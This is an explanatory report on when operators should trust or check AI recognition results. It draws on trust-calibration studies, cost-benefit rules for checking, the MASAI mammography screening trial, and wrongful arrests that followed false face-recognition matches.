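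The introductions explained about 3 percent of the variation in how well people's trust in individual results matched the program's performance, while the set of 15 cases each person saw explained about 31 percent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than information given beforehand. But part of the gap may come from their method, because the program was right more often in some sets than in others. A person who gave every result a trust rating of 70 percent would appear well calibrated with one set and badly calibrated with another. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings.

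The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Many operators are in the same position. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient whose scan the software cleared, so their trust in it can be as poorly calibrated after years of use as it was on the first day.

A general disclaimer, such as "results may contain errors", helps operators even less than the warning about altered pictures. It appears with right and wrong results alike, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that any particular result is right. Operators can only ignore it or trust every result a little less, which makes them reject more correct results as well as more wrong ones.

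Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A disclaimer on all 1,000 doesn't help anyone find the 50. Suppose instead that a warning about poor lighting appears on only 100 results, which include 30 of the errors. Then 30 percent of the results with a warning are wrong, compared with about 2 percent of the others. An operator with time to check 100 results would know to start with those that have a warning. But operators may be less likely to catch the other 20 errors if they assume that results without a warning are correct.

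### Explanations help with some tasks

An explanation is also specific to one result, and might let the operator spot a mistake in the system's reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with other kinds of support in three experiments with science and engineering students.

In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a map of the parts of the picture that most affected its answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

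The second experiment gave 100 students ten hard puzzles. Students without the AI got 24.6 percent right. The other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles, and they got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding explanations, maps or probabilities made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities. This gap is worrying, but with only 20 students in each group it could be due to chance.

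Written explanations worked much better in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Students got 72.5 percent right with explanations written by the AI, 48.5 percent with its answers alone, and 47.0 percent with probabilities. The AI was again right 60 percent of the time, so students given probabilities would have done better by accepting every answer. Even students given the AI's explanations corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

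Students' ratings of their trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although their accuracy differed by up to 25 percentage points. A deployer who compared the displays by asking users how much they trusted each one would not have learned which one worked.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped with logic questions because the questions and explanations were both in words, so a reader could compare them step by step. To check a written explanation of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes. The researchers used different AI models for the two tasks, so they can't be sure this was the reason. If it was, a paragraph about why two faces match would probably help an officer less than two large, clear pictures.

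### Trust after the first mistakes

People adjust their trust when they find out whether results were right, but often at the wrong time. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked with 16 text-based AI agents in 24 matches. An agent could answer quick-fire questions for its team, but a wrong answer could cost points, and the team could mute the agent for the rest of the game. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90 percent confidence, when the answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

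The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. But teams muted agents at the best moment only 9 percent of the time. They acted too late in 73 percent of cases, when the agent might already have lost them points, and too early in 18 percent, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20. The researchers identified the best moment with hindsight, so no team could have found it every time.

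Teams still saw a muted agent's suggestions on other questions, where the humans gave the final answer, so they could use its knowledge even if they no longer trusted its judgment about when to interrupt. They also learned which suggestions to accept. When two agents disagreed and one was right, teams went from picking the right one 27 percent of the time to 75 percent over the tournament. Unlike the participants who rated the melanoma program, the quiz players could see which agents had been right.

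An operator's own experience, however, is a small and unreliable sample. Suppose 100 operators each receive 20 results from the same system, which is wrong 5 percent of the time. About 36 of them will see no errors and may conclude that the system makes none, while about eight will see three or more and may conclude that it is hardly worth using. An error statement based on thousands of results can correct both impressions if operators see it before they have formed a firm opinion.

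Operators will sometimes be right to doubt the statement of expected errors. If a system is wrong 5 percent of the time, only about one in 3,000 batches of 20 results would contain six or more errors by chance. An operator who sees that many should report them, because the system is probably being used in conditions that the test did not cover. The deployer should also tell operators how past cases turned out, including those where they rejected the system's result. Otherwise they will never learn which of the rejected results were correct.

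### Disagreement about what good trust is

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Sixteen of the experiments measured the accuracy of final decisions, but this measure has a similar weakness. Someone who accepts every result from a system that is right 95 percent of the time will also be right 95 percent of the time, without judging any of the results.

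Newer experiments record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI gives a wrong one. Researchers exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis classify displays of AI uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for this. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results may not apply to trained police officers or radiologists.

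In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) propose a single measure based on results. They add up the value of the best possible decisions in a series of cases, subtract the value of the decisions the people and the AI actually made together, and attribute the difference to badly calibrated trust. This usefully counts serious mistakes more heavily than trivial ones. But if an officer and a face recognition system both fail to recognise a wanted man, the measure records a loss even though no adjustment of the officer's trust could have prevented it.

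*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a broader objection. It argues that trust calibration makes sense only when there is a known correct answer and a fixed decision to make. In its example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI tool for advice as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance, so the hiker's trust was justified on that point, but the more important question was whether to take the shorter path at all.

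The first part of this objection mostly doesn't apply to recognition systems, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The second part still applies, because an officer can learn from an error statement how often a match is right, but not whether the police still have a good reason to stop the person.

### When the system answers in sentences

General-purpose AI models that interpret images or recordings can include a warning in the answer itself, and their developers want them to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) states that they should avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. Both documents describe the developers'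 aims, so a deployer still has to test what a model does.

Recent tests with text give reasons for caution about stated confidence. Gor and colleagues found that it was close to useless for choosing between answers when humans and AI disagreed. When the quiz players chose an answer because of an agent's stated confidence, they were right 52.3 percent of the time, though they rarely chose on that basis, so the figure rests on few cases. In one case, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent gave carbon with 93 percent confidence, and another gave nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87 percent. As with similarity scores from different developers, a higher number from one agent did not mean stronger evidence than a lower number from another.

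The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Cohen and colleagues found a similar problem in a newer model, ChatGPT-5, which often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers in the experiment with logic questions. Because they had chosen questions so that four in ten of its answers were wrong, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

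These tests did not measure how well stated confidence works for photographs or recordings, where a model can also misperceive the input. In the visual puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, so the researchers had to give it the numbers before it wrote its explanation. Readers could not have known this from the finished text. Current models read images better, but a fluent description still doesn't prove that a model read the image correctly.

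Evidence that the user can check helps more. In the quiz, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. Citing evidence was also the only feature that ranked among the strongest predictors of both whether an answer was right and whether people accepted it. An explanation about a photograph would point to something visible in it and mention anything important that the photograph doesn't show.

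Suppose a walker photographs a plant with white flowers and asks a model what it is. "This is cow parsley" gives no hint of doubt. "This appears to be cow parsley, but I may be mistaken" is little better, because the model could attach the same words to every identification. A good answer would be:

> This is probably cow parsley, but it could be hemlock, which is poisonous. The leaves and flowers fit both. Your photo doesn't show the stem, which is usually smooth with purple blotches on hemlock and slightly hairy on cow parsley. A close photo of the stem would help. It isn't safe to eat any part of the plant based on this picture.

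The walker now knows which mistake to worry about and what evidence would make it less likely. The answer contains no percentage, because a figure such as "85 percent sure" would be falsely precise unless somebody had tested the model's calibration. It mentions hemlock even though cow parsley is more likely, because eating hemlock is much more harmful.

The same approach works for speech. If a dose could be "fifteen" or "fifty", the transcript should give both and mark the time so that the doctor can replay those two seconds. If the transcript had only a general warning at the top that it may contain errors, the doctor would have to replay the whole recording to find them, and probably wouldn't replay any of it.

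## Deciding which results to check before acting

Operators can decide consistently which results to check by comparing the harm a check is likely to prevent with the time and effort it takes. For example, a doctor who isn't sure whether a transcript should say "fifteen" or "fifty" will replay two seconds of the recording, because the check is quick and a wrong dose could kill, but she won't replay the whole hour to find a missing comma.

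### When a check pays for itself

The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the result is wrong.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong result.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one.
- *C* is the cost of the check.
- *f* is the chance that the check rejects a correct result.
- *G* is the loss when it does.

The check costs *C* every time. It prevents the loss *L* when the result is wrong and the check catches the error, and it causes the loss *G* when it rejects a correct result. An operator should therefore check when

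*p* · *d* · *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *G*

Suppose police are about to arrest a man because of a face recognition alert. The alert has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, about the same as the Metropolitan Police's alerts. The other figures are invented. A wrongful arrest does £20,000 of harm. Questioning the man and examining his documents costs £5 of officers' time and catches 90 percent of errors, but it leads officers to release 2 percent of wanted people, at a loss of £500 each.

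Expected gain = 0.005 × 0.9 × £20,000 = £90

Expected cost = £5 + 0.995 × 0.02 × £500 ≈ £15

The check is well worth making, even though the alert is right 199 times out of 200. The error rate at which it stops being worthwhile is

break-even *p* = (*C* + *fG*) / (*dL* + *fG*)

Here that is about 0.08 percent, or one wrong alert in 1,200.

A check can cost more than it saves if it catches too few errors or is overcautious. If it caught only 10 percent of errors, as might happen when a colleague glances at the same two pictures, the gain would fall to £10, less than the cost of the check. If officers were overcautious and released 20 percent of wanted people, the cost would rise to about £105, again exceeding the gain.

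Now suppose software labels the people in a family's photo album and gets 5 percent of the names wrong. A wrong name causes 10p worth of annoyance. Checking a name takes 5p worth of somebody's time, catches 95 percent of errors, and makes 1 percent of the correct names wrong. On average, a check saves about 0.5p and costs about 5.1p, including the errors it introduces, so the family should check only names with more than a 53 percent chance of being wrong. The album software makes ten times as many errors as the police system, but its results need less checking because the errors do little harm and the family can correct them as they come across them.

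The hardest quantity to estimate is *L*, which must include the harm to the arrested man and his family as well as any compensation the police pay. A rough estimate is often enough. In the arrest example, the check would be worthwhile for any loss above about £3,300.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) use a similar rule in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* to calculate the most that is worth paying for a human review. For the arrest, that would be about £80.

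### Accept, check or reject

Some results are so doubtful that an operator should drop them without checking them. The theory of when a recognition system should decline to answer goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, under this theory, the system should decline whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds a fixed loss from declining. In a two-category example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), where the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80 percent, no when it is below 20 percent, and decline in between.

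In the arrest example, the two kinds of error do unequal harm and the check is imperfect, so the bands are less symmetrical:

| Chance that the alert is right | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|
| Above 99.92% | Act without a check |
| 80.5% to 99.92% | Check, and act if the alert passes |
| Below 80.5% | Drop the alert |

The lower limit is this high because the check misses one error in ten, and each miss leads to a wrongful arrest, which does 40 times as much harm as releasing a wanted person. A check that caught 99 percent of errors would reduce the lower limit to about 30 percent, so police could use many alerts that they would otherwise have to drop.

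A deployer that has calibrated its scores can translate these probabilities into score bands. Suppose results in four successive bands are right 30, 70, 92 and 99 percent of the time. With the weaker check, operators should drop results in the two lower bands and check those in the two upper bands, because even the top band isn't reliable enough to act on without a check.

Some deployers will refuse to put a number on the harm of a wrongful arrest. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. A deployer can set the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted results and accept as many as that limit allows, or it can fix the share of cases the system must handle and minimise the errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of rule as putting a number on harm does. The rule ranks cases by expected loss and refers those above a cut-off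 for checking.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule gives the best balance between errors and rejections only if the probabilities are accurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

Confidence scores that are too low waste reviewers' time. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a program classified 270 pictures of surface defects on industrial products and referred the 237 results (88 percent) with less than 90 percent confidence to a person. Only two of those results were wrong. Both were among the 14 with less than 60 percent confidence, so a 60 percent cut-off would have caught them with 14 reviews. Two errors are too few to justify the lower cut-off, but they suggest that 90 percent was too high.

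*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied programs that assign every pixel of an image to a category. The best method removed 79.5 percent of the errors by referring 25 percent of the pixels for checking. Referring the same number at random would have removed about 25 percent. The remaining errors were in pixels that the method did not refer.

### Learning when to hand over

A system's low confidence in a result is a reason to ask a person only if that person is likely to do better. In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer, in which a program learns from past cases when to hand a decision to somebody else, taking account of that person's accuracy and biases. Such a program might handle a blurred face itself if its human reviewer can't recognise it either, and refer a clearer face that the reviewer usually identifies correctly.

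*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a learned rule on small photographs of objects, with three simulated experts whose answers came from real people's labels. The learned rule was more accurate, at lower cost, than a simpler rule that consulted an expert whenever the program's confidence fell below 50 percent. Part of this advantage came from choosing better experts, because the simpler rule picked its expert at random.

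Henrique and Santos tried a related method, which uses the details of a case and everyone's opinions to estimate which opinion to trust. On data from earlier experiments, it scored 10 to 38 percent more than the people had. They did not test whether people would follow its advice in live decisions.

A deferral program also has trouble learning about its own mistakes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a system that receives human feedback only on the cases it refers, often after a delay. If the system wrongly accepts a whole class of results, nobody reviews them and it gets no evidence that it should have referred them.

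### When the system is confidently wrong

Any rule that refers only low-confidence results to a human reviewer will miss errors made with high confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-processing networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated damage such as cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, the networks' average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but their confidence stayed so high that the referral rule accepted nearly every answer without review.

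Recalibrating with temperature scaling could not counteract the loss of calibration. Another recalibration method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

A deployer can reduce this risk by also requiring checks for reasons unrelated to the score. It can measure cloud, blur or face size directly and require a check whenever the image falls outside the tested range. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes a similar safeguard, a fixed action for unfamiliar inputs, but cautions that this doesn't make a system robust to every change in conditions.

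Reviewers should also check a random sample of the results that the system would normally accept, because otherwise nobody will discover that the top score band has become unreliable. The sample has to be large. Under the rule of three, police would need about 3,600 independent alerts without an error to show that the error rate in that band was below 0.08 percent, the level at which checking is no longer worthwhile. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 log has about 2,900 alerts, 17 of them false. No published police record therefore comes close to justifying arrests on unchecked alerts.

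### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for varying the amount of checking comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one more per 2,300.

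A risk score can show where a second reading is most useful. In earlier studies of the AI program Transpara, the tenth of scans with the highest scores contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening. If the cancers that only a second reader spots are distributed in the same way, a second reading finds one such cancer per 260 scans in the top tenth and about one per 17,000 in the rest.

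The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this approach in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, the AI system Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the scores, and they could also display the system's marks on suspicious areas after a first look at a higher-risk scan.

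*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

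| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the trial, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The main question was whether less human checking would let more cancers through. The researchers set a limit in advance of 20 percent more interval cancers than in the control group. They observed 12 percent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore met its safety limit but did not prove that the new procedure reduces interval cancers.

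The trial doesn't show how many of the extra cancers would have harmed anyone. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), so many of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women didn't need. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

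The AI decided how many radiologists read each scan, but its scores and marks could also have helped them find cancers, and the trial can't separate these effects. The radiologists still filtered the AI's results heavily. Hernström and colleagues had told them to recall every woman whose scan was in the top 1 percent of risk unless it was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9 percent of this group.

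MASAI supports replacing the second reading of most scans with a risk score, but not removing the only remaining radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial. The researchers used a single AI product and one manufacturer's X-ray machines, so a screening programme with other equipment should run its own test before adopting the same cut-off.

### Actions that always need a check

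In the arrest example, the check is worth making overall, but the officer has little personal reason to make it. The officer spends the time, while most of the £20,000 loss from a wrongful arrest falls on the person arrested. If a wrongful arrest causes the officer only £200 worth of trouble, the check saves the officer 90p on average and takes £5 worth of time. A deployer that leaves the choice to its operators will therefore get too few checks, even if they all judge their own interests correctly.

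Experience can make officers less inclined to check alerts. If 0.5 percent of alerts are wrong, an officer has about a 50 percent chance of handling 138 alerts without seeing a wrong one. After that many correct alerts, checking may seem pointless. A wrong alert will look much like the others, so the officer can't save time by checking only the alerts that look wrong.

Some losses also cannot be reversed, such as a night in a police cell, even if the police apologise and pay compensation. The cost rule treats 1,000 losses of £20 as equal to one loss of £20,000, which is reasonable for photo tags but much less so when one innocent person bears the whole loss.

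A deployer should therefore require a check before any action that could deprive someone of their liberty, health or livelihood, even if the law doesn't require one. Some areas of medicine already do this. When a program gives a mammogram a high score, surgeons wait for a biopsy before removing a breast. The biopsy provides evidence that was not in the image.

Deployers seldom have the evidence to show that a compulsory check is unnecessary. The strongest objection to the check is that it wastes effort once a system is accurate enough, which would be true if the system were known to be wrong less than once in 1,200 alerts. A deployer would have to establish that rate for its own cameras and for every group of people they record. Until it does, skipping the check saves a few minutes but may lead to an innocent person's arrest.

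A rule requiring a check should specify both the check and the action it must precede. An officer can satisfy "A human reviews every alert" by glancing at the screen. A better rule is "Officers may not arrest a person until they have compared the person's name and date of birth with the police record", because the comparison could expose an error and a supervisor can later confirm that it was done.

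### When there is no time to check

A school guard who sees a gun alert may not have minutes to check it. The harm that a delay could cause counts against checking, but the expected harm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real.

Suppose one alarm in 2,000 is real, and a guard needs 30 seconds to look at the picture. If a gunman is in the building, that delay does £1 million of harm on average, so the expected cost of waiting is £500 per alarm. Locking the outside doors needlessly costs perhaps £100, so the guard should lock them before looking. Sending armed officers into a corridor full of children costs perhaps £20,000 in risk, so the officers should wait until the guard has looked. If one alarm in ten were real, the expected cost of waiting would be £100,000, and the officers should go in immediately.

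Most emergencies allow a reversible first step, such as locking the doors. Armed officers can set off immediately and learn on the way what the guard saw. When a camera reports the number plate of a stolen car, police can follow the car and read the plate themselves before they stop it. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour without closing the customer's account. In each case the check happens while the first step is under way, so it causes little or no delay.

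Reversible steps still do some harm. In a district whose 100 schools each have two false alarms a year, a lockdown for every alarm would needlessly frighten students and staff 200 times a year. Temporary measures can also become permanent if nobody reviews them. The deployer should set a time limit, after which the doors open or the bank releases the payment unless someone has confirmed the result.

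### When there are too many results

Reviewers with too many results to check may rush all of them and catch fewer errors than if they had checked only some properly. Suppose 120 alerts arrive in an hour, but a reviewer can properly examine only 60, catching 90 percent of the errors in those. Examining a random 60 would catch 45 percent of all the errors on average, so the reviewer would do worse by rushing through all 120 and catching only 40 percent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the similar point that, when review capacity is limited, the downside of referring another case depends on how many are already waiting.

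A deployer can raise the threshold so that fewer alerts arrive, or choose more carefully which ones to check. The results most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to check, as the title of *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) suggests. A parking fine based on a smudged number plate might have a 20 percent chance of being wrong and cost the driver £100, while an arrest might have a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong and cause £20,000 of harm if it is. A check that catches 90 percent of errors is then worth £18 for the fine and £90 for the arrest. Even a very doubtful result isn't worth reviewing if the reviewer has no evidence that could settle it.

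A queue does not justify skipping a compulsory check, whatever order reviewers work in. If nobody is free to check an alert, the police should postpone the arrest. A force that regularly has to do this needs more reviewers or a shorter watchlist.

### When the machine is better than the checker

A check by someone less accurate than the system can make decisions worse. Suppose a system is wrong 5 percent of the time, and accepting a wrong result does as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of its errors but rejects 10 percent of its correct results will prevent 3 wrong decisions per 100 cases and cause 9.5. This reviewer would do more good than harm only by rejecting less than about 3 percent of the correct results.

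There is evidence that people who get help from an AI can score lower than they would by accepting its answers. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 percent with GPT-4's help and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, participants who saw an AI's probabilities for visual puzzles scored 60.5 percent. The researchers calculated that the score would have been 69.5 percent if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next. Participants would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors but overruled far fewer of its correct answers.

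AI can also match specialists at reading scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, cites the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists (margin of error 93 to 104 percent). According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, another 2026 review, the AI would have recalled 1.55 percent of the women, compared with 2.93 percent for the radiologists.

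These results are a good reason not to let a weaker judge overrule a stronger one on the same evidence, but a much weaker reason to abandon checks, because a checker can use evidence that the system lacks. A receptionist may be worse than software at comparing faces but can still read the name on a visitor's passport. In cancer screening, acting on the AI's positive result still leads to a check, because a woman it recalls has further tests before anyone treats her.

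Operators can also limit the reviewer's powers. A reviewer who disagrees with a highly accurate system could ask for another photograph or test but not reverse the result alone. This keeps most of the benefit of a second opinion and reduces the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes.

### Results that say nothing is there

Operators naturally check alerts, because they are expected to act on them. They usually do nothing further after a negative result. Sánchez cites a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images. The software detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease. The other 12.8 percent received a negative result, which gave them no reason to seek a second opinion.

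Some false negatives get corrected even if nobody checks for them. A traveller whom an airport gate fails to recognise will go to a border officer. But a patient with an undetected tumour has no reason to complain, and neither does the victim of a burglar whom a camera failed to recognise. Deployers should concentrate their checks on negatives like these, where the person harmed can't tell that the system made a mistake.

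Removing human readers from low-scoring scans can reduce the number of cancers detected. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a 2023 study by Dahlblom and colleagues in which AI acted as a gatekeeper for the radiologists. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls fell from 36 to about 28 per 1,000. The AI therefore avoided about 19 recalls for each additional cancer missed. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed cancer does, but a screening programme should make the choice openly.

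The cost rule also applies to negatives. Suppose 0.4 percent of the scans that software clears contain a tumour, each missed tumour does £50,000 of harm, and a second look would find 31 percent of these tumours. A second look is then worth £62 per scan, so it is worthwhile if it costs £10 in a radiologist's time and £4 in needless recalls. But if only 0.01 percent of the lowest-scoring scans contain a tumour, a second look at one of them is worth about £1.55, and the radiologist's time is better spent elsewhere.

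The 31 percent comes from *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women who had developed interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37. These women were already known to have cancer, so a routine second look would probably find signs in fewer scans. The other 82 scans showed no signs visible to a radiologist, so only a different kind of evidence could have helped.

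*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial in which researchers used an AI score to identify women whose mammograms had been judged clear but who were in the top 6.9 percent for risk. They invited these women to take part and randomly selected some of them for an MRI scan. This directs an expensive check to the negative results most likely to be wrong.

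AI can also check scans that people have judged negative. In another part of ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans above a set AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had judged them negative. Detection rose from 4.50 to 4.84 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 2.93 to 3.1 percent.

A system's confidence is an especially poor guide to whether a negative result is right when the system is looking for something rare. Singh and colleagues studied a method that gives each case a set of possible answers and refers the case to a person unless the set contains exactly one. If a deployer requires the sets to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, the method can meet that target while including the right answer for 96 percent of common cases and less than 1 percent of rare ones. It may therefore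 clear almost every rare case without referring it. Setting the target separately for each category raised the share of rare cases whose sets contained the right answer by an average of 62 percentage points. The study used tables of figures, such as bank and medical records, but a system that looks for rare tumours or guns could fail in the same way.

### Which results to check

| Situation | What the operator should do |
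|---|---|
| An error does little harm and is easy to undo, as with a photo tag | Accept the result and correct errors as they appear |
| The action could cost someone their liberty, health or livelihood | Check every result before acting, whatever its score |
| The result is too doubtful for the available check | Drop it or look for new evidence |
| The image is unlike those in the test | Check the result even if the score is high |
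| Waiting could cost lives | Take a reversible step at once and check while it is under way |
| There are more results than reviewers can handle | Check those where a check prevents the most harm, and postpone serious actions on the rest |
| The system is more accurate than the reviewer | Check against evidence the system did not have |
| The result is negative and a miss would be serious | Check those with the highest risk scores and a random sample of the others |

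## Carrying out a check that can catch the error

A check is most likely to catch an error when it fails for different reasons from the system. If software confuses two people because they look alike, a colleague who compares the same two photographs may easily make the same mistake. A work rota that shows where one of them was at the time is more likely to reveal the error, because it doesn't depend on what they look like.

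### Why a second look can add so little

Suppose 0.5 percent of a system's alerts are false, or 500 in every 100,000. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 30 percent of the false alerts, 150 remain:

0.5% × 30% = 0.15% of all alerts are both false and confirmed

If the reviewer confirms every look-alike, all 500 remain. The check has removed nothing, and the police are now surer of 500 wrong results.

The 30 percent in this calculation is easy to underestimate. A reviewer who may wrongly match only 2 percent of random pairs of strangers may wrongly confirm far more false alerts, because the software has selected those pairs for their likeness. The reviewer's errors are independent of the system's only if the reviewer does no worse on false alerts than on other pairs of different people. A deployer should therefore test reviewers on pairs that the software has wrongly matched.

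The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, puts the average error rate of professional face examiners in simulated searches at about 30 percent. The complaint argues one side of a lawsuit, and the figure doesn't separate false confirmations from missed matches, but the figure does suggest that the example is realistic.

A second reviewer may help very little. Suppose 140 of the 150 remaining false alerts got through because the faces are so alike that anyone would confirm the match, and the other 10 got through because the first reviewer was careless. The table compares three ways of rechecking these 150 alerts.

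| Second check | False alerts still confirmed |
|---|---|
| Another reviewer, whose errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's | 45 |
| Another reviewer, whom the same likenesses mislead | about 140 |
| Records of where the person was, which expose 90 percent of errors | 15 |

Looking again can still catch some errors. A person can see at once that the software has matched a child with an adult, or that a shadow has hidden half the face. A new photograph also helps, because it can show a scar or an ear that was not visible in the first one.

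### Line-ups built around the search result

After a face search, police often show a witness a line-up of the candidate's photograph and five "fillers", which are pictures of other people. If the witness picks the candidate, the police seem to have two separate pieces of evidence.

But the search picked the candidate for looking like the culprit. The police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate, most of whom will look less like the culprit than the candidate does. A witness with an accurate memory of the culprit may therefore pick the candidate even when the culprit isn't in the line-up.

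Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60 percent of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. If police suspected an innocent man because of his phone records, witnesses might pick him 8 percent of the time, so a pick would multiply the odds of guilt by 7.5. If police found him through a face search, witnesses might pick him 50 percent of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.2. Starting from even odds, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 88 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

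The ACLU argues that such an identification merely repeats the match. This is slightly too strong, because a witness may remember something the camera didn't record, such as a mole or the colour of the culprit's eyes. But the police can't tell from the answer whether the witness relied on such a detail.

Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, reports that after Detroit's third known wrongful arrest, the city's police chief acknowledged that moving straight from a search to a line-up could "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect".

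An officer's memory can mislead in the same way. In the case of Nijeer Parks, an officer who had seen the suspect said that the search result matched the face he remembered. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, police did not wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.

### Counting the wrongful arrests

The ACLU keeps a count of people US police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false face recognition result. The count rose from at least seven in April 2024 to 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 that June. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relied on a Fox News report.

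These are minimum figures, because cases can take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but her case became public only in 2026. Part of the recent increase therefore reflects older arrests.

In at least eight of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up, so the line-up failed to protect an innocent person. These cases don't show how often line-ups fail, because a witness who rejects an innocent candidate may prevent an arrest, and the case then never reaches the list.

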